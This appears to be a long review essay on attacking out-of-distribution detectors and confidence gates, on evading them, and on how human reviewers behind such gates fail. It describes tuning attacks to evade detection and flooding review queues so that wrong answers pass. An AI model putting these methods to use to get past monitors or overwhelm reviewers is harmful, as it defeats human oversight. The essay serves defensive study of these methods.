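In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detectors of adversarial images. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know which defence was in use. The detectors relied on properties thought to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones, but Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial images need not have those properties.

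Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked classifiers trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They took images unlike the training data, such as handwritten digits and holiday-style photographs from the internet, and altered them until the classifier confidently assigned them to a category of the attacker's choice. A detector called ODIN, which uses an adjusted softmax confidence, caught more than 78% of the unaltered images in every dataset while flagging 5% of normal ones. With changes of up to 16 brightness steps, it missed between 97% and 99.8% of the digits and photographs. The attack needed no separate term for evading detection, because it already aimed for high confidence, which ODIN treats as a sign of familiarity.

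There were exceptions. On the same network, ODIN still caught nearly all altered images that had started as random noise, though it missed nearly all of them on another network. A second detector, which relied on a classifier trained to be unsure about unfamiliar images, missed at most 47.5%. Removing every limit on the changes to the images still did not bring its miss rate near 100%. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that this network's gradients were too uninformative to guide their attack well. If so, the detector did well partly because the attack's search method was weak, and an attacker with a better method might fool it more often.

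They also found that adversarial training made a network resistant to attacks on images like those it was trained on, but helped much less with other images. A network trained on attacked photographs gave the attacker's chosen answer for 22.9% of altered photographs of the familiar kind, but for 87.9% of altered noise images.

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked detectors by altering unfamiliar images to look familiar and familiar ones to look unfamiliar, changing each pixel by at most one brightness step. On the same ten-category photographs, with the limit set to let through 95% of familiar images, the best existing detector accepted 4% of unfamiliar images normally and 99% under attack. Most gates would probably do somewhat better, because the limit in the test still had to let through 95% of familiar images after the attack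 had made them look unfamiliar. An operator who sets the limit in advance would wrongly reject honest cases instead.

Chen and colleagues then trained a network on both kinds of altered image. Its detector accepted 42% of unfamiliar images under the same attack. On a dataset with 100 categories it accepted 89%, so the training barely helped, but on traffic signs it accepted only 0.7%. The defence may have worked so well on traffic signs because they look very different from the photographs that served as unfamiliar images.

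Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary attacks on the classifier. The detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of the attacked photographs, at a threshold that flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Chen and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat and therefore familiar. That definition is reasonable, but it means an OOD detector can work as intended and still miss the classifier's error.

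By 2022, several detectors had been trained against pixel-level changes. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested them with geometric changes instead, rotating, shifting, stretching and skewing unfamiliar images to search for the combination that each detector rated most familiar.

One hardened detector, ROWL, had an AUROC of 99% on unaltered faces, 81% under pixel noise and 37% under geometric changes. Another, ATOM, held up much better on house numbers, with an AUROC of 99.2% under pixel noise and 91% under geometric changes. But when Yoon and colleagues used an image generator to create new house numbers and searched for ones that would fool ATOM, its AUROC fell to 62%. Unlike ROWL, a detector called CSI was weaker against pixel noise, which cut its AUROC on house numbers to 63%, than against geometric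 changes, which cut it only to 94%. Training a detector against one kind of change therefore doesn't reliably show how it will handle another.

These searches used only the detector's output score. An operator who lets outsiders see that score gives them a way to tune their inputs.

### TriScore and an attacker who knows about it

If attackers can deceive any single score, a detector might combine several that fail for different reasons. Gursoy and Mansard built TriScore on this idea. They attached it to two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), all of which sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

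TriScore combines an energy score, the test with mirrored and cropped copies, and a measure of how close the answer is to changing. The last measure compares the top category's lead over the next four with how quickly that lead shrinks as the network's internal features change. TriScore uses up to 5,000 ordinary photographs to put the three scores on a common scale, then gives the most weight to whichever looks most unusual for the image.

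Gursoy and Mansard first tried ten attacks that ignored the detector. TriScore beat 15 other detectors on each of the four classifiers, with an average AUROC between 62% and 72%. But with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, it caught only 6.4% to 13.2% of the attacked ones, compared with 5% for random flagging.

They then gave the attacker full access to TriScore and its settings. The attack altered 2,000 photographs per classifier, taking 40 small steps on each and changing each pixel by at most four brightness levels in total. They rescaled the gradients for error and undetectability to the same length, so that only the weight on undetectability controlled the balance between them. For each weight, the table gives the share of photographs that the classifier got wrong and TriScore failed to flag.

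| Classifier | Weight 0 (detector ignored) | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

At the best weight for each classifier, between 86% and 99% of inputs were misclassified and went undetected. The attack changed the answer for at least 99.7% of the images that the classifier had originally classified correctly, so when it failed, it was almost always because the detector caught the input.

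The table's figures include mistakes the classifiers make without an attack. They misclassified about 24%, 15%, 20% and 19% of the untouched photographs, in row order. On Swin-T, an attacker who ignored TriScore gained nothing, because 16.3% is below the ordinary error rate, while an attacker who took TriScore into account got almost everything through. However, the figures for attackers who ignore the detector depend a good deal on the attack. In the earlier test with ten attacks, TriScore on Swin-T caught only 6.8% of attacked images.

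The ordinary error rates also explain the last column. At a weight of 4, the attacker's results on every model are within three percentage points of the classifier's error rate without an attack, so the attack had almost stopped causing new errors. This is probably because the attack moves each pixel up or down according to the sign of the weighted sum. When the two goals require opposite changes to a pixel, a large weight nearly always makes the attack choose the change that helps the image look ordinary, which leaves too few pixels to change the classifier's answer.

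Gursoy and Mansard counted any wrong answer, whether or not the classifier was confident in it, but a lenient confidence threshold would have stopped very few of these images. The same images also got past five other detectors, including maximum softmax, at least 99% of the time at the same 5% limit, so nearly all the wrong answers were confident enough to pass a gate that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs. A much stricter gate might have caught more, but it would also have rejected more honest cases.

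Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who targets it, and limit their claims to attackers who don't. For future work they suggest adding randomness, or steps that block the gradient. Attackers have often got around such measures by replacing the blocking step with a smooth approximation. The TriScore attack used a similar workaround, treating one hard-to-differentiate quantity as a constant at each step.

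### Why another test looked more hopeful

Kalita and Singh's check on whether an answer survives six mild changes seemed to put attackers in a real bind. Raising the attacker's limit from four brightness steps to eight gave much the same pattern:

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the answer | AUROC of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 1 | 86% | 67% |
| 5 | 9% | 5% |

Kalita and Singh conclude that under this objective an attacker can fool the model or stay stable, but can rarely do both. They tried no stronger attack, so they do not claim robustness.

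The choice of weights could account for much of the difference between the two studies. Kalita and Singh tried three, and Gursoy and Mansard tried six. Testing TriScore on ResNet-50 with only the weights 0, 1 and 4 would have given success rates of 77%, 71% and 24%, which might well have suggested that trying to evade the detector only hurts the attacker. Intermediate weights reached 96% and 95%. The two studies' weights aren't directly comparable, because Kalita and Singh added their two terms without rescaling the gradients, so the best weight against their check could be below 1 or between 1 and 5.

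They also reported attack success and detection separately, and the middle row is less reassuring than the conclusion suggests. Its AUROC of 67% is in the range TriScore achieved against careless attacks, when it caught at most 13% at a 5% limit. If the consistency check behaves the same way, roughly three-quarters of inputs would be both wrong and undetected at a weight of 1. This is a guess, because detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a particular limit.

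Some of the difference may be real. Kalita and Singh used 20 steps where Gursoy and Mansard used 40, and their images were much smaller. A colour image 32 pixels square contains 3,072 numbers, while classifiers like those in the TriScore test usually take images 224 pixels square, with 150,528. Small changes add up over the inputs, so an attacker with 49 times as many inputs has far more freedom to pursue two goals. The check may also be harder to evade than TriScore, because the wrong answer has to stay the same under six changes, including random noise that the attacker can't predict exactly.

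Kalita and Singh proved a result that helps to show what an attacker would have to do. Call the gap between the two highest raw scores the margin, and let d be the distance that a mild change moves the whole list of raw scores. The change can alter the answer only if

margin ≤ √2 · d

An attacker who gives the wrong answer a large enough margin therefore makes it stable without extra effort. Plain attacks produce very confident errors, yet the check still caught many of them, so d must often be large for attacked images. To evade the check, an attacker would have to increase the margin while keeping d small, which the proof does not rule out.

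The TriScore test better shows what a determined attacker could do, because it used a wider search and counted the combined outcome. Kalita and Singh's result is a good reason to test their check against stronger attacks, but three weights are too few to justify installing it as a defence.

### Tramèr's factor of two

The failure of so many detectors raises the question of whether detecting an attack is any easier than classifying the input correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, if computing time is ignored, detecting attacks of a given size is as hard as correctly classifying inputs under attacks half that size.

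A system with a detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the untouched image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn a system that is robust to changes of up to eight brightness steps into a classifier that never rejects an image and gives the right label for changes of up to four.

The new classifier first runs the old system and uses its label if there is one. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within four steps of it for one that the system accepts, and uses the label the system gives that one.

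This works because the search stays within the distance at which the old system is robust. If an attacked image is at most four steps from the untouched image x, any image within four steps of the attacked one is at most eight steps from x. At that distance, the old system either rejects an image or labels it correctly, so the search can't yield a wrong label. The search also always finds an accepted image, since x itself is within four steps of the attacked image and the old system accepts it.

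Engineers who design error-correcting codes rely on the same argument. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The proof can be used to check published claims. Tramèr took 14 detectors from the research literature and worked out what their reported results implied about classification. In 12 cases, they implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, one detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attack, when the best known classifier reached only 30% under the same attacks. None of the 12 had been presented as such a breakthrough. It is more likely that the tests were too weak, since most included only fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

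One of the 12 faced attacks designed against it, but the numbers didn't make sense because its developers allowed changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Changes that large can often turn a 3 into a genuine 8, and no detector should be able to tell that the image was altered.

The proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, because the search through nearby images would take far too long for a real network. A sceptic could also argue that robust classification might be easy with unlimited computing time, in which case good detectors would be no surprise. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computation on each answer, and that a lack of training data seems to be the obstacle. The construction needs no extra data. This argument is fair, but it rests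 on current experience rather than on the proof.

The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs can't exceed the total distance through a third. The usual measure for stickers, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, doesn't satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't cover attacks that start from an unfamiliar image, like those of Sehwag and colleagues, because its definition of robustness concerns altered versions of normal inputs.

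Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust to changes of four steps, one can build a detector for eight by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within four steps. A system that can defer to a human can therefore, in principle, withstand changes twice as large as one that must always answer. However, the detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier is fragile. The best results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two.

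### What detectors are still good for

Detectors remain useful against accidents, when nobody is trying to deceive them. On unaltered photographs from outside the training categories, the best of the detectors that Gursoy and Mansard compared had an average AUROC of 87%, and TriScore had 83%. The detectors that did best on these photographs tended to lose the most under attack, so an operator has to decide whether accidents or attacks matter more. Three that rely on internal features lost 26 to 28 percentage points under careless attacks, while TriScore lost 17.

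Out-of-distribution detectors can also stop some careless attackers, including those who reuse an attack built for an undefended model. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the most effective signal against such attacks was how far the network's internal features moved when they applied the six mild changes, with an AUROC between 89% and 94%. However, most detectors look effective until someone designs an attack against them, and nobody in that study did so for this signal.

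A detector mainly makes a skilled attacker do more work. The attacker has to learn that the detector exists, get a copy or a stand-in, and tune a weight. This is not very hard with full access, as six weights and 40 steps per image were enough against TriScore. It is harder through an interface. Sehwag and colleagues needed about 3,000 queries per image to attack a commercial content-moderation service that returned its confidence scores. An operator can limit queries, and can increase the number an attacker needs by returning only the decision, without the confidence or unfamiliarity score.

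Detectors also add computation and review work for the operator. TriScore runs the network forwards three times and part of it backwards three times for each image. Kalita and Singh's check made classification 8 to 15 times slower. A 5% false-positive limit sends one honest case in twenty to a reviewer, even when no one is attacking.

A detector's flag is a good reason to look at a case, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the case is safe. On Swin-T, the detector failed to flag 99.4% of the images the attacker had tuned, compared with 95% of normal images. By Bayes's rule, an unflagged image was therefore very slightly more likely to be hostile than one the detector had never examined.

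## What an attacked gate passes and what it sends to reviewers

An attack can make a gated system act on wrong answers that score above the threshold and so reach no reviewer. It can also push the confidence of right answers below the threshold, so reviewers spend time on them instead of on the cases that need attention. A test that counts only wrong actions misses this second harm.

Hu and colleagues measured both harms in JevAdvBench, which tests Jev and eleven other typed decision models.

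### Wrong answers that pass

The gate test began with questions that a model answered correctly, with a confidence of at least 0.8, when nobody was attacking. Hu and colleagues then altered the inputs in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. When they sent Jev the unaltered questions again, 99.4% of its answers stayed above the threshold, and none of those was wrong. Under attack, only 58.7% stayed above it, and 23.5% of those were wrong. At these rates, of every 1,000 attacked requests, the service would act automatically on 138 wrong answers and 449 right ones, and send the other 413 to a person.

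The average covers twelve kinds of attack that vary widely in strength. None of the answers that passed under the weakest attack were wrong, compared with 98.1% under the strongest. Because 42.1% of answers passed under the strongest attack, about 41% of those requests ended in a wrong action. A real attacker has no reason to keep using methods that fail, so 41% is probably a better guide than the 13.8% average to what an attacker could achieve against Jev after some trial and error.

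Raising the threshold to 0.99 helped. Only 7.9% of the answers that passed were then wrong, so wrong actions fell to about 3% of attacked requests. But Jev automated just 37.7% of requests, and people had to handle the other 62.3%. (The two thresholds use somewhat different sets of questions, because each counts only those that Jev answered with that much confidence before the attack.)

The table compares Jev with eight open models at the 0.8 threshold, ordered by how often an attacked request ended in a wrong action.

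| Model | Accuracy without attack | Answers that passed | Wrong among those that passed | Wrong actions per attacked request | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider-4B | 86.1% | 78.5% | 42.5% | 33.3% | 21.5% |
| jevhome-ettin-1b | 64.7% | 67.2% | 35.7% | 24.0% | 32.8% |
| Open-Jev-9B | 79.6% | 72.2% | 28.5% | 20.6% | 27.8% |
| StartLux Instant | 90.4% | 70.7% | 25.3% | 17.9% | 29.3% |
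| Jev | 92.9% | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% | 41.3% |
| CLM | 51.3% | 77.6% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 22.4% |
| jevhome-E | 48.5% | 54.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 45.5% |
| Von | 55.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 50.2% |
| Kev-4B | 83.5% | 51.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 49.0% |

Decider-4B's confidence stayed high under attack, so it kept most of its automation but acted wrongly on a third of attacked requests. Kev-4B's confidence fell, so it took few wrong actions but sent nearly half the requests to people. An operator choosing between them is partly choosing between more wrong actions and more work for reviewers.

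Three of the four models with the fewest wrong actions answer only about half of ordinary questions correctly, so few operators would want them. Kev-4B looks much better, but Hu and colleagues tuned their attacks on Jev and only replayed them on the other models. Every figure for the open models is therefore a minimum, and an attack designed for Kev-4B might do considerably more damage.

Training a model for better calibration did not reduce wrong actions under attack in the one direct comparison. Hu and colleagues tested two versions of a smaller Decider model, one with an extra training stage that rewarded calibrated answers. Wrong actions came to 21.9% of attacked requests without that stage and 22.0% with it. This is unsurprising, because the extra training used ordinary tasks and no attacks.

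The exact percentages are uncertain, because Hu and colleagues used language models to judge whether an altered question still had the same right answer. On a small sample, these judgements agreed with another model's labels only 65% to 75% of the time. The attacks overturned 46.3% of Jev's right decisions, or 32.3% under a stricter count that treats every discarded alteration as a failed attack. Even the lower figure is far above the 0.17% error rate on repeated, unaltered questions.

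*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A threshold of 0.85 stopped most hijacked answers on four of seven systems, including two versions of Jev. On those four, 0.3% to 4.9% of confident decisions became wrong answers that still passed, compared with about 20% on two other systems and nearly 90% on the last.

Both JevAdvBench and *JevBreak* may understate the risk, because their searches stopped once they had produced the wrong answer, whether or not the model was confident in it. An attacker who knew about the gate would keep searching for one that passed. On the four systems where the 0.85 threshold worked, the median hijacked answer had a confidence between 0.61 and 0.75.

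Khanmohammadi and colleagues targeted the confidence score in their attack on models that answer questions about images. For one model and benchmark, the accuracy of the answers that passed the gate fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Their attacker had full access to the model, which an outsider attacking a hosted service lacks. The result is a reason to test gates against attacks on the score, but the operator of a typed decision model can't use it to estimate how much worse the figures would get.

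### Right answers that fill the queue

An attack that fails to change an answer can still create work for reviewers. Birur and colleagues found that, depending on the system, failed attacks lowered confidence below 0.85 in 66% to 91% of the confident decisions they targeted. These decisions would otherwise have gone through automatically, but a reviewer now has to confirm each one even though the answer was right.

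Review teams usually have little spare capacity, so relatively few attacked requests can overwhelm them. Suppose a service receives 10,000 honest requests a day and sends 500 of them to a team that can handle 600. If 41.3% of attacked requests end up in the queue, as they did with Jev, an attacker can fill the remaining 100 places by sending 243 requests, which increases traffic by 2.4%. At the 91% rate, 110 requests are enough.

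Delays grow well before the team reaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average time from arrival to decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can finish in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. A reviewer who can finish 60 cases an hour and receives 50 takes six minutes on average to clear each one, counting the wait. If 58 arrive, the average is 30 minutes. An extra eight cases an hour have made everyone wait five times as long, including the people behind the honest requests. If more than 60 arrive, the backlog grows for as long as the attack lasts.

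*Escalate or Close* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how fast a second tier fills. It tests fast models that screen web requests and escalate suspicious ones to a slower second tier, which handles ten requests a second and so is clearly not a person. The fast models are allowed to escalate 5% of ordinary traffic, and at that rate the second tier fills when about 200 requests arrive each second. With harmless requests that resembled attacks, it filled at 122 requests a second behind Clef, a hosted decision model, at 99 behind Jev, and at 30 behind a simple model based on short sequences of text.

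Clef escalated nearly all the requests that had been altered to be harder to screen, so about ten a second were enough to fill the review queue. The simple model, which had handled the lookalikes worst, escalated at most 5% of the altered requests. An operator could refuse all such requests outright, but that rule would also refuse 7.0% of the distinct requests in the study's recorded traffic.

Some services send doubtful cases to another model, which is faster than a person but can share the first model's weaknesses. Birur and colleagues looked at 641 combinations of a case and a chosen wrong answer, using only cases that all seven of their systems normally got right. An attacker could force the wrong answer on at least one system in every combination, and on all seven in 72 of them. Each attack was tailored to one system, so this doesn't mean that a single input would fool them all.

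An attacker can cause wrong actions without improving the attack, by sending enough volume to flood the review queue, because the operator may lower the threshold to shorten it. On the systems where a threshold of 0.85 worked, more than half the hijacked answers had a confidence above 0.60. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.60, most of the attacks that the gate had been stopping will pass.

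Flooding also changes what a reviewer expects to find. In a hypothetical example, a normal queue holds 500 cases, and the machine is wrong in 200 of them. An attacker adds 1,500 cases that the machine gets right but with low confidence. The machine's error rate in the queue falls from 40% to 10%, so a tired reviewer who approves everything will be right 90% of the time.

### False alarms before a real attack

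Armies have often used false alarms to make an enemy easier to surprise. The 1980 CIA paper on deception maxims tested whether this works, using Whaley's collection of battles. Surprise followed in 24 of 26 cases (92%) with false alerts beforehand and in 132 of 198 cases (67%) without them.

The U.S. Army's older manual repeats these percentages but wrongly presents the 67% as the success rate of deceptions without false alerts. The 198 cases also include many battles in which the attacker tried no deception, and surprise was much rarer in those, so the comparison makes false alerts look more effective than they were.

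The other figures allow a fairer comparison. Of Whaley's 131 cases with deception, 123 achieved surprise. According to the manual, false alerts accompanied deception in 23 cases, all of which achieved surprise. If the tables cover the same battles, as their totals suggest, that leaves 108 cases of deception without false alerts, of which 100 achieved surprise.

| | Cases | Cases with surprise | Share |
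|---|---|---|---|
| Deception with false alerts | 23 | 23 | 100% |
| Deception without false alerts | 108 | 100 | 93% |
| False alerts without other deception | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The advantage of false alerts among deceptions is therefore seven percentage points, not 25, and it is based on eight failures. If those eight had been distributed at random among the 131 deceptions, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none involved false alerts. Only three cases used false alerts alone, which is too few to support any conclusion about them. Whaley's data are consistent with the idea that false alarms wear defenders down, but they are weak evidence for it.

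On 17 August 1943, the RAF sent 597 bombers to attack Peenemünde, a German rocket research station on the Baltic coast. For some time, small groups of Mosquito aircraft had flown the same route to bomb Berlin, sending people along the way to their shelters and prompting German fighters to take off. On the night of the raid, eight Mosquitoes flew the route again. According to the Army's manual, the Germans took them for the start of another attack on Berlin and sent 203 fighters there.

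The British lost one Mosquito and 40 of the bombers sent to Peenemünde. Those 40 were 6.7% of the main force, a heavy loss by the standards of that summer. According to a postwar German account, the ruse saved another 160 bombers. That figure is hard to check, but the ruse must have reduced British losses, because it drew 203 fighters to the wrong city.

The earlier alarms in this case were real, since the Mosquitoes had bombed Berlin. A German officer who checked the records would have found that such alerts deserved a response. An attacker can mislead a review team in the same way by sending it a run of cases that need attention, then sending more of them while the important attack goes somewhere else.

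Jamming also preceded the Channel Dash of February 1942, the escape of three German warships from Brest. Accounts differ on how the Germans got British radar operators used to it. The Army's manual describes jamming at the same time every day, while the Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* describes noise that the Germans gradually increased over three days. In both accounts, there was no sudden change to alert the operators.

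According to an RAF account, the ships came within range of the coastal stations at about eight in the morning on 12 February, and jamming made them hard to spot. A new radar on the cliffs above Dover still tracked them clearly, moving north-east at 25 knots. The British first took them for air-sea rescue aircraft. Aircraft fly much faster than 25 knots, although one circling over a search area might move slowly along the coast.

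At Dover, the sensor worked, but the people who could have acted on its information explained it away. The jamming was only partly to blame, because low cloud had also kept the morning's air patrols from seeing the ships. Still, the incident shows that a doubtful case is not necessarily safe once it has reached a human.

### Whether people correct a confident machine

Many systems let a person stop a confident decision as well as settle a doubtful one. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system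 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, made the opposite choice on 26 September 1983. The satellite warning system he was monitoring reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov reported a false alarm because ground radar had not confirmed the launch and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

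Both cases were accidents, so Petrov's success is weak evidence of how he would have done against a deceiver. He noticed that the warning didn't look like the attack he had been trained to expect. Sunlight on clouds caused the warning, and it could have matched his expectations only by chance. An enemy who wanted a Soviet response would have tried to simulate a believable number of missiles.

People also overrule machines that are right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe how the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule to distrust the machine more would therefore have helped in the Tornado case but done harm on the *Vincennes*.

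Experiments can test this more systematically. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a strict measure that counts only the cases where a person first answers correctly, then changes the answer after seeing a wrong one from the machine. This leaves out cases the person would have got wrong anyway.

Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. This is consistent with the idea that training helps, but the study can't show that training caused the difference. Fewer than half the cadets invited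 took part, and a 12-minute survey involves none of the pressure that a Patriot crew was under.

Workload probably makes matters worse, though the evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A reviewer with a long queue has a strong reason to avoid extra effort. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed findings on whether time pressure itself increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

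A machine's good record can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with machines that were always highly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that an attacker could exploit this, because users who have seen a run of right answers relax their checks and may miss a serious error later. In their simulations, more frequent attacks did not always do more harm, because visible errors also lead people to stop relying on the machine.

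Those users were simulated, and real ones rarely appear in this research. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. Their search filtered titles and abstracts by keyword and similarity, so it probably missed some, but even several times nine would be very few.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector on written statements. The participants departed further from its verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it judged that someone was lying. Their changes either made the results worse or had no effect. Accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences that most machine decisions don't, so the result may apply more to lie detection than to reviewers in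 general. Still, it shows that a higher confidence score doesn't always make people defer more to a machine.

A reviewer in a gated system mostly sees cases that the machine has not answered, and the usual calculations assume that the reviewer then performs as well as someone working alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together.

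The clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw a message that "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. The table gives the results for the diagnoses on which the AI was wrong or would have deferred.

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown, mostly wrong | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
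| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or paid more attention to the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction. Missed treatments rose even though every clinician in that group had first ticked a box confirming that a deferral didn't mean the condition was absent.

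Clinicians who had used such tools before seemed to cope better. Their rate of missed treatments rose by two percentage points when the AI deferred, compared with 13 among the rest. But they were also older on average and more often physicians, and the study was too small to show whether experience, age or profession explained the difference.

This gate was close to ideal because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. An attacker who lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions would make the gate withhold good advice instead. For example, the model could correctly detect pneumonia, but the gate would hide the finding, and the doctor could be wrongly reassured by its absence.

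An attacked system's overall accuracy depends heavily on its reviewers. With Jev's results at the 0.8 threshold, 58.7% of attacked requests pass and 76.5% of those answers are right. If reviewers are right on about 90% of the rest, as Chatrath and colleagues assumed in their clinical audit, the whole system is right 82% of the time. If the volume of cases and the lack of an answer from the machine reduce reviewers' accuracy to 60%, the system's accuracy falls to 70%, even though the gate passes no more wrong answers than before.

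## Checking against evidence the adversary does not control

An adversary who deceives a machine can often deceive a reviewer who sees only the same input. The obvious remedy is to consult another source. The theory behind this comes from the wartime physicist R. V. Jones, who developed it partly from playing telephone hoaxes, which are easy because the victim has only a voice to judge by.

The 1980 CIA paper on deception maxims describes Jones's lemma: deception gets harder as the target gains channels of information, but a deceiver who controls several of those channels becomes more believable. Jones's own examples were radar and naval mines. Chaff worked best against radar of a single frequency, because strips cut for one wavelength return a much weaker echo at others. The hardest mines to sweep were those that fired only when they detected a ship's magnetic field, its noise and the pressure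 change it causes in the water together. A minesweeper can imitate the magnetic field by towing a cable that carries a current, but imitating all three signals takes something very similar to a ship.

Such a mine is a gate with no human behind it, and the minesweeper's crew tries to make it act on nothing.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a system checks three channels before it treats an aircraft as friendly, and an enemy can fool each channel half the time. If the channels fail independently, the enemy fools all three with probability

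0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Now suppose the enemy has a single trick that beats all three channels together and works 30% of the time. When the trick fails, the enemy still fools each channel separately with probability q. To keep the rate for each channel at 50%,

0.3 + 0.7q = 0.5, so q ≈ 0.286

and the enemy fools all three with probability

0.3 + 0.7q³ ≈ 32%

Extra channels would hardly help if the same trick can fool all of them. Ten independent channels would cut the enemy's success rate to about one in a thousand, but with a shared trick it never falls below 30%. Testing the channels one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each fails half the time whether or not they share this weakness.

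The same figures show how far to trust agreement between the channels if half the aircraft are hostile and friendly ones always pass all three checks. When the channels agree that an aircraft is friendly, they are right 89% of the time if they fail independently, but only 76% of the time if the enemy has the shared trick. If the enemy controls all three channels, they are right 50% of the time, the same as with no checks at all. A system that assumes independence will report 89% confidence in all three cases.

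Designers can't measure how often an undiscovered trick would succeed, but they can make such a trick harder to find. A radar and a thermal camera rely on different physics, so an attacker has to fake both an echo and a temperature. If two organisations keep separate records, the attacker has to corrupt both. The Germans lacked this protection before Normandy, because the many agents who reported to them all worked for the British. Models trained on different data are less likely to share a weakness. Older records help because it is hard to tamper with a record from last year, and longer observation helps because an attacker who can fool a sensor for a second may not manage it for a minute.

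### Several models, one input

The cheapest second opinion for a model is another model, but both usually read the same input, which the attacker may have written.

Language models share many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

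Buying better models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. A rule requiring two confident models to agree would miss such errors. But that test covered only 46 questions, and not all of its results were statistically significant.

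Attacks also transfer between models. The inputs that Hu and colleagues tuned on Jev overturned 46.3% of its correct decisions. When replayed on eight open models, the same inputs overturned 34.0% to 51.7% of those models' correct decisions. If fooling Jev and fooling a second model were independent, an attack would fool both 16% to 24% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, because inputs that fool Jev may be more likely to fool the second model too. An attacker with access to both models could also tune the input on both.

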